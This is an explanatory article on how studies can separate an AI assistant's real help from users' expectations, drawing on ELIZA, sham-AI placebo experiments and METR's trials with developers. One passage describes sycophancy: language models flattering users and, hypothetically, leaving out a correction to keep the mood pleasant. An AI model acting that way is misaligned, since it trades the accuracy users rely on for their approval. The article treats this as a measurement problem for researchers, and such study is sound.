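# How to test whether an AI collaborator helps, apart from what its users expect and feel

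## What a study of AI help measures, and how belief gets into it

Studies of human-AI collaboration test whether people do better with an AI system than without it. Much of the evidence comes from users' own reports of how useful the assistant was, how good the result is and how much time they saved. These reports depend on the system, but also on what users had heard about it beforehand and their impressions of it while they worked. An *expectation effect* is a change in people's ratings or performance caused by what they believe about a system rather than by anything it does. To measure what the system itself adds, a study has to separate out this effect, much as medical researchers do when they compare a drug with a sugar pill.

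The difficulty dates back to ELIZA, which most histories count as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. People typed to it on a remote typewriter, which then typed the program's reply.

*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's January 1966 paper introducing the program, describes the procedure in full. The program scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords (the largest dictionary he had tried held about 50), replacing "my" with "your" and "you" with "I" as it went. A rule attached to the highest-ranking keyword split the sentence into parts, and another rule put some of them into a stock phrase. For example, the program turned "You are very helpful" into "I are very helpful", split off the last two words, and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful". It would have handled any other words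 in that position the same way, whatever they meant. If a sentence held no keyword, the program printed filler such as "Please go on" or brought back a phrase it had stored earlier.

In the paper's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Much later the user types "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend. The question looks insightful, but the program produced it by reusing a stored phrase. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every reply before that one responds only to the line just before it, so readers themselves supply any connection they find among those replies.

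Weizenbaum had picked a setting that invites people to read meaning into the replies. The script for this conversation imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, rather than that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, whether or not it is realistic.

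There is less evidence of how people reacted to ELIZA than its fame suggests. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no number of subjects and described no test. In 1967 he told a story that has often been repeated since. His secretary, who had long watched him work on the program, asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. Weizenbaum took her request as evidence of the illusion of understanding. It may have been, but he was watching her type, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't think understands them.

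Weizenbaum's story also grew in later tellings. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, puts the story next to the claim that short exposures to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston (2024) quote this passage alongside the plainer 1967 version. In a recording of Weizenbaum that the podcast 99% Invisible used, he asks the secretary to sit down at the keyboard, whereas in the earlier version she asked him if she could use it.

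Weizenbaum reported that people were told before their first conversation with the machine to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave the role. Someone who follows those instructions will produce a transcript full of confidences, regardless of what they believe about the machine.

The published dialogue doesn't help much either. The program's lines are reliable. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) restored the original program on an emulated computer of the period, and it reproduces the printed conversation almost exactly. But Berry and Ciston found drafts in the MIT archive, some corrected by hand, in which the user's lines change from one version to the next, and they think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

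There is at least one clear case of false belief from those years. A vice president of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a computing firm, found a note inviting him to type messages into a teletype that was running a version of the doctor program, and he took its replies for those of his colleague Daniel Bobrow. The secretary knew she was typing to a program and the vice president did not, and an experimenter would want to vary that knowledge on purpose. Weizenbaum saw this, and in his 1966 paper he asks what role the initial instruction to the subject plays, and what people who know they are dealing with a machine come to believe about it. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for such experiments. An outline of them survives among Weizenbaum's papers, but he never carried them out.

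The tendency to credit a simple program with human understanding is now called the *ELIZA effect*. People can show it even when they know they are using a program, as the secretary did. That case is the more instructive one here because nearly everyone who uses an AI assistant today knows what it is.

### What can lie behind a high rating

A user might rate an assistant six out of seven for usefulness because it was useful. For example, the assistant might find the missing bracket that caused an error in a household-budget spreadsheet, so that the totals appear. The system *contributed* something in the sense that the totals would have appeared even if the user had thought the assistant worthless.

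The six may also reflect what the user expected. If two colleagues receive the same meeting summary, but one is told it comes from the firm's expensive new AI and the other that it comes from the old note-taking software, the first may find it sharper. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon described a similar experiment with television sets in 2000. People watched identical news segments, but those whose set was labeled "News Television" judged the segments better and more informative than those whose set was labeled "News and Entertainment Television".

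Expectation can lead people to find meaning in advice that has none, as well as bias their judgement of it. In the late 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems over a microphone. The answers were random, but participants still made sense of them and often said they could tell at a glance what the counsellor meant. The experiment shows that one person can supply much of what makes a conversation seem helpful. It did not test whether the advice did anyone any good, because Garfinkel was studying how people make sense of talk.

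A system's manner can also affect how users rate it. Suppose a student shows two assistants the same cover letter and both give her the same three corrections, but one begins by calling the letter thoughtful and wishing her luck. She rates that one higher. Part of her response may be *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits such as understanding, feeling or intention to a machine. Part may be pleasure at being praised. Language models tend to praise users. Their tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism is called *sycophancy*. In this case the warmth didn't make the help worse, because the student still got all three corrections. If the friendly assistant had left one out to keep the mood pleasant, her rating might have gone up even though the help got worse.

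Nass and his colleagues gave the best-known account of such responses in *Computers are Social Actors* (1994). They held that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though the same people readily agree that a computer has no feelings. In a 1997 experiment, people did more work for a computer that had earlier "helped" them. But E.-J. Lee reported in 2010 that although participants liked a flattering computer better than one that made generic comments, they were also more suspicious of what it told them and dismissed its answers more often. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. Researchers who repeated early experiments some thirty years later found that people no longer responded to desktop computers in the old way. That finding may not hold for today's chatbots, which behave much more like people than desktop computers do. The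 size of the effect probably depends on the system, the users and how busy they are, so each study has to measure it afresh.

The last source of a high rating is the user's sense of what the researcher hopes to find, which has nothing to do with the assistant. A nurse tries out a scheduling tool that a colleague has spent months building. The colleague hands her the feedback form and waits, and she writes down a six although she thinks the tool deserves a four. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues that reveal to participants what the researcher hopes to find and so shape their answers. A questionnaire with the heading "How did AI improve your work?" also gives such a cue. Weizenbaum's instruction to treat the typewriter as a psychiatrist was a strong cue of this kind.

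All of these can contribute to the same six points, and some may raise the number while others lower it. A user who distrusts AI may give a low score to a tool that saved him an hour. The number alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Asking users to set their expectations aside is unlikely to help, because they have never used the same system without those expectations and so have nothing to compare.

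### What "better" refers to

How much this matters depends on what the study is meant to find out. "Collaboration quality" can refer to at least the quality of the product, the time and effort spent, what the user learned, and the user's wellbeing. A pupil who has an assistant write an essay on the French Revolution may get a better essay, save an hour and feel good, but learn nothing about the subject. There is then no single answer to whether the collaboration went well. Users' own reports are also more reliable for some of these outcomes than for others.

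A user's opinion is often weak evidence of the product's quality, because people tend to ask for help with things they find hard to judge. Someone who needs a letter in Portuguese but doesn't read the language may see that the letter looks fluent but can't tell whether it is right. Even a competent writer judges a draft partly by how it was produced, so a pleasant exchange with the AI can improve their opinion of a paragraph, while other readers will see only the text.

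A study has to measure time and effort separately. Only the user knows how hard the work felt, but a user who was absorbed in the work, or who did something else while waiting, may badly misjudge how long it took. A computer log gives the actual time and is easy to collect.

It is hard for people to judge how much they have learned, at least while they still have help. A clear explanation makes readers feel they have understood, and the feeling is much the same whether or not they could reproduce the argument the next day. A study can test what they learned by taking the assistant away and giving them a new problem.

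Users are the best available judges of their own wellbeing. If a person says that a conversation left her calmer, a researcher has no grounds to overrule her about that moment using an outside measure. Her report can still be biased towards what the researcher wants to hear, and calm this evening is weak evidence of how she will be in three months. But her impression is part of what the researcher is trying to measure, whereas with the Portuguese letter the user's impression only interferes with the measurement.

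### The vocabulary of trials

The methods for separating an AI collaborator's help from what its users expect and feel come mostly from medicine. To illustrate them all, suppose a charity wants to know whether an AI assistant improves the grant applications its volunteers write, and 200 volunteers agree to take part in a study.

*Random assignment* means that chance alone, such as a computerised coin toss, decides which volunteers get the assistant. If volunteers chose for themselves, the enthusiasts would pick the assistant, and the study would compare enthusiasts with sceptics as much as AI with no AI. Random assignment spreads enthusiasm, skill and free time about evenly across the groups, along with traits that nobody recorded. This balance holds on average, but in a small study one group may still get the better writers by luck.

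The *control condition* is whatever the other volunteers do instead of using the assistant. They might work alone, use a search engine, or follow a printed guide. "The assistant improved the applications" always means that it improved them compared with the control condition. An assistant that looks excellent compared with working alone can look mediocre compared with a good guide.

Random assignment does not remove expectation effects. It makes the groups alike at the time of assignment, but half of the volunteers then learn that they have a chatbot and the rest learn that they don't. From then on, the assignment itself makes beliefs differ between the groups.

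*Blinding* addresses this problem. Blinding a study means keeping participants, staff, raters or analysts from knowing who received which condition. The charity can easily blind the people who grade the applications by removing every sign of how each one was produced. Blinding the volunteers is much harder, because they will almost certainly notice whether they have an assistant.

Researchers can hide whether the assistant does anything useful by using a *sham*. In a drug trial, the sham is a pill without the active ingredient. A *sham AI* is a system that researchers describe to participants as AI assistance but that does nothing useful. Several teams have run experiments with one. A sham can be used in two kinds of study with similar names. A *placebo study* compares a sham with no assistance to find out whether belief alone has an effect. A *placebo-controlled study* compares a working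 system with a sham to find out what the system adds beyond the effect of belief.

### Whether belief is a nuisance or part of the benefit

There is a reasonable case for counting the effects of users' beliefs as part of an assistant's help. Suppose a tenant has put off writing to her landlord about a broken boiler for weeks. With an assistant open, she feels less alone with the task and finishes the letter in an evening. If the letter is good and the landlord repairs the boiler, she benefits just as much even if half of the improvement came from her confidence. Outside the laboratory, everyone who uses an assistant believes something about it, so a study that removes belief describes a situation that never occurs. Weizenbaum granted a version of this even for ELIZA. He wrote that the user's assumption that the replies had a purpose "has a crucial psychological utility" because it preserves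 the sense of being heard.

The argument is sound, but only for gains that occurred, such as a better letter that the tenant wrote because she felt more confident. If the letter was no better and she merely rated it higher, her pleasant evening may count as wellbeing but not as quality of the letter.

Those who want to exclude belief from the estimate have different concerns. The tenant's confidence came from the reputation of AI assistants in general, so a worse product with the same reputation would have given her the same confidence. Her confidence is therefore no reason to prefer this assistant or pay more for it. The effect also may not last. If it rests on novelty or advertising, it could disappear after a month of wrong answers, which a one-afternoon study would miss. Misplaced belief can also do harm, since people check a system less when they trust it. Weizenbaum raised this concern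 in the same paper when he noted how easily a program creates an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserves credibility, adding that "a certain danger lurks there".

The two camps disagree less than it appears, because they are asking different questions. Some invented numbers for the charity make this visible. Say that graders who know nothing about the conditions give the applications an average of 60 points out of 100 when volunteers work alone, 64 when they have a sham that they take for a real assistant, and 70 when they have the working assistant. Write N, S and W for the three averages. Then

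W − N = (W − S) + (S − N), or 10 = 6 + 4.

A charity deciding whether to introduce the assistant needs the 10-point gain, which it gets by comparing the assistant with what its volunteers do now. That figure should include the effect of belief, provided that the volunteers who later use the assistant will believe roughly what the participants believed. A developer who wants to know whether the system itself is any good needs the 6-point gain over the sham. Now suppose a poorer assistant with the same reputation brings the average to 66. That is 6 points better than working alone, but a system that did nothing would have produced 4 of those points. If the effect of belief wears off and the rest remains, the good assistant's gain falls to 6 points and the poorer one's to 2.

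The 6 points from the subtraction measure only what the system adds for people who believe in it. The figure for sceptics could be smaller, because they may ignore good suggestions, or larger, because people who trust the assistant too much may accept bad ones. To find out, researchers have to vary what people hear about the system separately from what they get.

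## Experiments in which the promised AI did nothing

In the charity example, S − N stood for what volunteers gain from believing in an assistant that does nothing. Several teams have measured that difference by promising people an AI and supplying none. Their results are of three kinds: what people expected before the task, how they rated the system or themselves afterward, and how well they performed, measured by counts or times. A raised expectation counts as an expectation effect only if it changes the ratings or the performance.

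### Sham features in games and news feeds

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) review the early work, much of it on games. Denisova and her colleagues falsely told players that a game was adjusting its difficulty to them, and those players found the game more immersive.

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One sham setting was a slider that supposedly controlled how popular the posts were but actually shuffled them. Shuffling may have helped users by showing them fresher or more surprising posts than a chronological feed would. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, raised this objection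 among others and repeated the experiment with 762 people from a probability sample of American adults. Participants had no slider, a working one or a sham, and the researchers varied the order of the posts separately. The sham still raised satisfaction, but much less than in the original study, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

Satisfaction rose only among people who moved the slider. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that expectation raised satisfaction, since people who expect a control to help will use it and then feel that it helped. That is plausible, but people chose whether to move the slider, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

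Hsu and colleagues had all three groups, so their experiment is both a placebo study, which compares a sham with nothing, and a placebo-controlled study, which compares a working system with a sham. Placebo-controlled studies are rare. Kosch and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for research on placebos in human-computer interaction. Of the 27 papers they included, only 4 compared a working system with a sham. The search could only find papers that used the word "placebo", so placebo-controlled studies presumably make up a far smaller share of all user studies.

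### Four cover stories

Kosch and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each set of letters into an English word. They told some participants that an AI would watch them through the webcam, read their stress from their pulse and facial expression, and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to suit them. The webcam came on and participants could see themselves, but the software recorded nothing and adapted nothing. In the first experiment, the researchers told a second group that mistakes would bring easier puzzles and correct answers harder ones, and a third group that the puzzles would not adapt. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles. Of the 369 people who took part online, the researchers analysed 255, after excluding those who misunderstood the instructions or barely tried. In the second experiment, 100 people, 75 of whom were analysed, did 40 puzzles with the webcam story and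 40 without it. Half did the puzzles with the story first, and half did them second.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a bad reputation would reverse the effect. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two similar letters it was, such as E or F. Electrodes on two fingers supposedly let an AI called AdaptiMind measure their stress and adjust the pace. One group read that early users had performed better with it and felt calmer. The other read that it had made users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was "very unreliable and risky". Everyone did 200 trials after being told the AI was active and 200 after being told it was inactive. The researchers analysed data from 64 people, but only 58 for performance.

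Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) studied risk-taking in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*. The 27 participants whose data were analysed wore a cap of electrodes that supposedly read their brain waves so that an AI could sharpen their attention with inaudible sounds. A hearing test and a two-minute wait for the sounds to "start" made the story more believable. Participants then played a card game in which most cards win a few points and one or three lose many. The number of cards a player turns over measures their appetite for risk. The cards lay face up for a second before the computer shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. The device was supposed to help players keep track of them.

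*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested a marketing claim. "AI washing" is the practice of overstating how much AI a product contains. Some computer mice, for example, are now sold as "AI-assisted" although the AI has no part in moving the cursor. Twenty-eight students used an ordinary office mouse three times: once as a plain mouse, once after the researchers said that predictive AI would smooth jerky movements and speed up long ones, and once after they said that a sensor under the left hand would tune the cursor to the body's signals. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the connection look real.

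All four teams compared a sham with no assistance, so none of the results shows what a working AI would have added.

| Experiment (people analysed) | Expected before the task | Rated after the task | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first (255) | Higher with the error story, no clear rise with the webcam story | Same pattern | 71% of puzzles solved with the error story, 68% with the webcam story, 71% with neither; no detected difference |
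| Kosch and colleagues, second (75) | 24.4 of 40 puzzles with the sham, 21.1 without | Still higher with the sham | 61.2% solved with the sham, 60.8% without; no detected difference |
| Kloft and colleagues (64) | Faster with the sham: 62 on a scale where 50 is neutral | Down to 55 on the same scale | 604 ms and 90.1% correct with the sham, 611 ms and 89.4% without |
| Villa and colleagues (27) | 480 points with the sham, 347 without | 4.4 of 7 for having done better with the sham; 4 is neutral | No direct effect on the number of cards turned |
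| Von Felten and colleagues (28) | 5.6 of 7 with either sham, 3.6 without | No detected difference in workload or usability | 5.6 bits per second with either sham, 5.5 without; no detected difference |

### Expectations before the task

The promise of an AI raised expectations substantially in every experiment but one. The mouse is perhaps the most striking case, because the students had presumably used one for years and still expected to do almost two points better on a seven-point scale. The exception was the first word-puzzle experiment, where the webcam story raised expectations only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. The same story raised them substantially in the second experiment, where each person faced both conditions.

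Kloft and colleagues found that people expected to do better with the AI even after reading that it made users perform worse. They call this an "AI performance bias". The team did not randomly assign people to the two descriptions, which weakens the comparison between them. They tested 30 people with the negative description, then 30 with the positive one, and alternated only for the last six. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

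They then ran a second study online with 95 people and analysed the data from 90. They call it a replication, but it repeated only the part about expectations. Nobody did the letter task, so it adds no evidence on performance. Everyone read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on. Those who didn't have to pass this check expected to get about 20 more letters right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who did have to pass it expected about 3 more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI. The negative description had therefore seemed not to lower expectations partly because some people had not taken it in. The remaining optimism seems to reflect a general faith in the technology. One participant wrote that AI models "enhance our performances",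 and had no doubt that this one would too.

Participants in these studies knew that there was a condition with AI and one without. The sham may have raised their expectations, but being told that one will get no help can also lower them. In the second word-puzzle experiment, people expected to solve 21 of the 40 puzzles without the AI and a little over 24 with it, and they solved about 24 in both conditions. Their forecast for the sham was accurate on average, while their forecast for working alone was too low, which hints that the prospect of no help had lowered it. To find out which forecast the cover story had moved, the researchers would have needed another group that never heard of an AI.

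### Ratings after the task

In the first word-puzzle experiment, people's average rating of their own performance fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on the seven-point scale once they had tried the task. It fell by about as much in every group, so people who had heard the error story still rated themselves above those promised nothing. The second experiment gave the same result with the webcam story.

People also believed they had seen the AI at work. Those who had heard the webcam story reported that the puzzles matched their stress, and those who had heard the error story reported that the puzzles responded to their mistakes. The second group could have checked whether an easier word followed each failure. Because the puzzles came in random order, one often would have by chance. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people remembered these coincidences and overlooked the times when the puzzles didn't fit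 the story.

The other experiments give less support for a lasting effect on ratings. Participants in the letter task still estimated that they had got more letters right with the AI, but when Kloft and colleagues asked whether it had improved their performance, the average answer was close to 4, the neutral point on a scale from 1 to 7. Villa and colleagues report that participants still believed in the device after the game, but they tested the ratings against 3 as the neutral point, when it should have been 4 on their 1-to-7 scale. With 27 people, chance could easily explain the difference between the average of 4.4 and 4. The average for "has improved my performance" was 4.1.

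In the mouse experiment, the questionnaire results differed from what students said in interviews. Workload ratings were nearly the same for all three versions. Usability scores were about 83 out of 100 for both the plain mouse and the "predictive" one, and 73 for the one with the sensor. One statistical test found a difference between the three, but another, better suited to the lopsided data, did not. Although the mouse and its settings were the same throughout, many students said in interviews that the predictive AI had made the mouse smoother and faster, and a few complained that the AI made them overshoot the target.

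The wording of the questions may explain some of this. People asked whether they did better with the AI than without it have to think about the AI, and most of what they know about it comes from the cover story, whereas they can judge whether a mouse is easy to use from having used it. Demand characteristics are also strongest in the interview, since the students were talking to the people who had just explained the technology to them.

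High expectations can also lower a rating. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people read favourable reviews of a game before playing it. Those who then found the game poor rated it lower than they would have without the reviews. The same effect may explain the sensor's score of 73, since the sensor came with the biggest promise and people had to sit with one hand on a box. The "AI" label doesn't always raise ratings either, as people tend to rate art less favourably if they believe a machine made it.

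### Measured performance

Kosch and colleagues found no effect of the sham AI on the number of word puzzles people solved. Their second experiment is the better test, and its two averages are almost equal. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the sham could still have raised or lowered the number solved by two in 40.

Kosch and colleagues did find that people with higher expectations solved more. In the first experiment the correlation was 0.25 overall, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with 0.40 among those who had heard the webcam story and 0.12 among those promised nothing. In the second, people whose expectations favoured the AI more strongly also did relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28). They read this as partial support for an effect of belief on performance.

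The correlation doesn't show that higher expectations caused better performance, because the researchers randomly assigned only the story each person heard. Someone who does the crossword every morning expects to do well at word puzzles, and does well, with or without a webcam. The difference between 0.40 and 0.12 might suggest that belief in the AI also had an effect, but with about 80 people in each group, it falls just short of statistical significance.

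The second experiment partly deals with the crossword problem, because it compares people with themselves. But participants made their second forecast after they had already done 40 puzzles. Someone who was improving towards the end of the first half would reasonably expect to solve more in the second half, and would also do so. If the AI came in the second half, the data would show a high expectation of the AI followed by a good score. The evidence about cause comes from the comparison the researchers controlled, in which the webcam story raised forecasts by about three puzzles but did not detectably raise scores.

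Of the four teams, only Kloft and colleagues reported a direct effect on performance. With the sham AI "active", people responded 7 milliseconds (about 1 percent) faster and got 0.7 percentage points more letters right, or one or two more in every 200. By comparison, practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick choices between two options. It treats a decision as a build-up of evidence, like a marker that starts halfway between two lines, one for E and one for F. What the person saw of the letter pushes the marker towards the correct line while random noise jostles it, and the person answers when it touches a line. The *drift rate* is the average speed of the push, or how fast the person takes in useful information. The *boundary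 separation* is the distance between the lines. If they are far apart, the person answers slowly but is seldom wrong, because it takes a lot of noise to carry the marker to the wrong line. The *non-decision time* is the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the letter and moving the finger. Each quantity affects the spread of right and wrong response times differently, so researchers can estimate all three from the data.

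With the sham AI, the estimated drift rate was about 6 percent higher, the boundaries were about 2 percent further apart and the non-decision time was about 4 percent shorter. The first two differences mean that people who thought the AI was on took in the letters a little faster and were slightly more careful before they answered. Kloft and colleagues think this may be because the participants felt more confident.

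The analysis may make the average effect look much more certain than it is. The 58 people gave more than 22,000 responses between them. The statistical models allowed each person a different baseline speed but assumed that the sham affected everyone by the same amount. If it sped some people up and slowed others down, the models were wrong to treat thousands of responses from the same few people as independent evidence of the average effect. A cruder check is to count people instead of responses. The paper gives the difference in response time as 0.12 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the square root of 58 gives a test statistic of about 0.9, below the usual threshold of about 2. The drift-diffusion estimates rest on the same assumption. So does the observation that the model predicted the effect even in people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, since a model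 that assumes the same effect for everyone will predict it for the sceptics too.

Kloft and colleagues also argue that demand characteristics can't explain their result, because people who had been warned that the AI would hurt their performance did slightly better with it. But that argument depends on the warning having changed what those people expected, and the team reports that it didn't. The warned participants may have assumed, like everyone else, that researchers who build an AI hope to see it work.

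In the card game, players did not turn over detectably more cards when they thought the device was on. Villa and colleagues found a link only with individual expectations: the more points a player expected to gain from the device, the more cards that player turned over with it than without it. This is a correlation, like the one in the word puzzles, and has the same weakness. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology claimed more when it publicised the study as *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*. It reported that most participants thought the device had helped, and that this "made them take on greater risks".

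The mouse experiment had the most precise measure of performance. Students clicked back and forth between two targets of varying width W and distance D. Under Fitts' law, a well-supported rule from 1954, the time a movement takes rises linearly with its difficulty, log₂(2D/W). Dividing difficulty by time gives a score in bits per second that reflects both speed and accuracy. Each student made 675 clicks, and the scores for the three conditions differed by about 1 percent.

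Von Felten and colleagues chose 28 people so as to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect, which would be an improvement of about half a standard deviation if both AI stories had helped equally. Here that is roughly 0.36 bits per second (6 or 7 percent), or nearly 10 points on the usability scale. The study was probably somewhat more sensitive than this for pointing, because a person's scores on such a task tend to be consistent. It would very likely have detected a large boost from belief. But a study of this size would miss an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, like the one in the letter task, about nine times in ten, and detecting it reliably would take more than 500 people. The null result therefore doesn't contradict Kloft and colleagues. Von Felten and colleagues had also predicted no significant difference in performance, but that prediction is easy to fulfil with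 28 people.

### From short tasks to long work with a language model

There is firm evidence that promising people an AI changes their expectations, mixed evidence that it changes their later ratings, and little evidence that it changes their performance. The pattern is similar in medicine, where an analysis of 130 studies cited by Kosch and colleagues found that placebos changed what patients reported much more than what doctors could measure. Sport is a partial exception, since sham supplements change performance there by about a third of a standard deviation, according to Kloft and colleagues.

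The laboratory tasks left little for belief to change, so their results do not show that belief hardly affects performance when people work with a language model. Someone who trusts AdaptiMind can concentrate harder on a flash of light but cannot delegate any of the task to it. With a chatbot, a trusting user may have it write the whole first draft, accept a figure without checking it, or keep asking after a sceptic would have given up. Each of these choices affects the result, for better or worse, and the user's next choice depends on that result.

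Hsu and colleagues recount a similar case from the dating site OkCupid around 2014. The site showed some users a high compatibility score whatever their real score was, and those users were almost twice as likely to start a correspondence and keep it going. The false score changed how people acted, and in a correspondence each person responds to what the other does. The letter task and the other three tasks had no such feedback.

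With the webcam, the electrodes, the sounds and the mouse software, the promised adjustment was one that nobody could see, so it was easy to leave out. But users would notice a chatbot that did nothing as soon as they asked it a question. A sham chatbot has to write something, and as ELIZA's users showed, people can find a good deal in stock phrases. The systems in these experiments also had almost no social manner and never praised or thanked anyone, so the results concern only expectation, not how anthropomorphism or sycophancy affects ratings.

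The experiments were also short. The word puzzles took 15 minutes in the first experiment and 40 in the second, and a session of the letter task took about 70 minutes. Expectations had already dropped by the end of a single sitting, and they might have disappeared after a month of use. But that would happen only if users could tell that the help was poor, which is hard with a long document or a large program. Even experienced software developers have misjudged whether an AI tool was making them faster.

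## Choosing outcomes that a good impression cannot raise

In the word-puzzle experiments, the promise of an AI raised people's opinion of their own performance but not the number of puzzles they solved. A study that relies on such opinions can report a benefit from a system that did nothing. The first design decision is therefore to choose one main outcome that the user's opinion cannot affect, and to record that opinion as a separate outcome. In the charity's study, the main outcome could be the score that graders give each grant application without knowing how the volunteer wrote it. Volunteers would also rate the assistant, but their ratings would not count toward the score.

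Having graders score the work removes only one of the ways belief can affect a result. A volunteer's admiration for the assistant can't directly raise the graders' score, but her trust in it can still change how she works, and so change the score. To measure this effect, researchers need to vary what people believe, for example with a sham AI.

### What developers believed about their own speed

The best-known case of users misjudging an AI's help comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using data from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to take part. They contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve, and had worked on their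 projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. For every job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use generative AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they recorded how long the job had taken, including time spent on any changes a reviewer had asked for. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

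If the developers had chosen their jobs after the coin toss, they might have taken on bigger ones when they had AI, or split one job into three and appeared to finish more. Because they defined the jobs beforehand, the only systematic difference between the two conditions was how the work was done.

The developers' jobs took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent longer). Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

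The figure of 19 percent comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the jobs at once:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. The effect of AI is exp(β) − 1. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent, but the developers' forecasts were slightly longer for the jobs where AI was allowed. Including F corrects for that difference. The correction is fair because the developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the result can't have influenced them. Beliefs are therefore useful in the analysis if researchers collect them before the assignment.

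The developers were quite good at forecasting which jobs would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. But the developers were wrong about how AI affected those times.

This trial is a good model even though the developers reported their own times, because METR checked those times against screen recordings. For the jobs with usable recordings, the recorded times gave a slowdown of 25 percent and the reported times 24 percent. So the developers were accurate about how long they had just worked. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. Users experience when they start and stop work, but to estimate how much time the assistant saved, they have to imagine doing the work without it.

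Belief may still have affected the measured times. Nobody was blinded, and several developers said that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was productive. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they should have lost little time to it unless they misjudged when it would help. In the notation of the charity example, the trial measured W − N, the difference between the working system and no system. That difference includes the effects of belief on behaviour, which may have made the result worse here.

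The developers may also have had good reason to like the tools. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69 percent went on using Cursor after the trial. A person can reasonably choose to work more slowly if the work is less tiring. If a study's only opinion question is "How useful was it?", the answers don't separate that benefit from a mistaken belief about speed.

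Similar errors occur elsewhere, and not always in the same direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Of the physicians, 86.5 percent thought they now spent less time on documentation. Heavier use of the scribes went with slightly less time, but physicians who perceived a saving were no more likely than the others to have had one. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, people wrote a small standard program 56 percent faster with the tool but estimated that it had made them only about 35 percent faster. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's estimate.

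### Newer tools and the same question

AI coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown in that trial is weak evidence about today's tools. The trial is still useful because it found a gap of about 40 percentage points between how much experienced people thought the tools had changed their speed and the measured change, after they had used the tools for many hours on work they knew well.

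METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update the measurement, and published the results in February (METR 2026). The 57 developers worked on more than 800 jobs. The ten returning developers needed 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new ones needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speedup.

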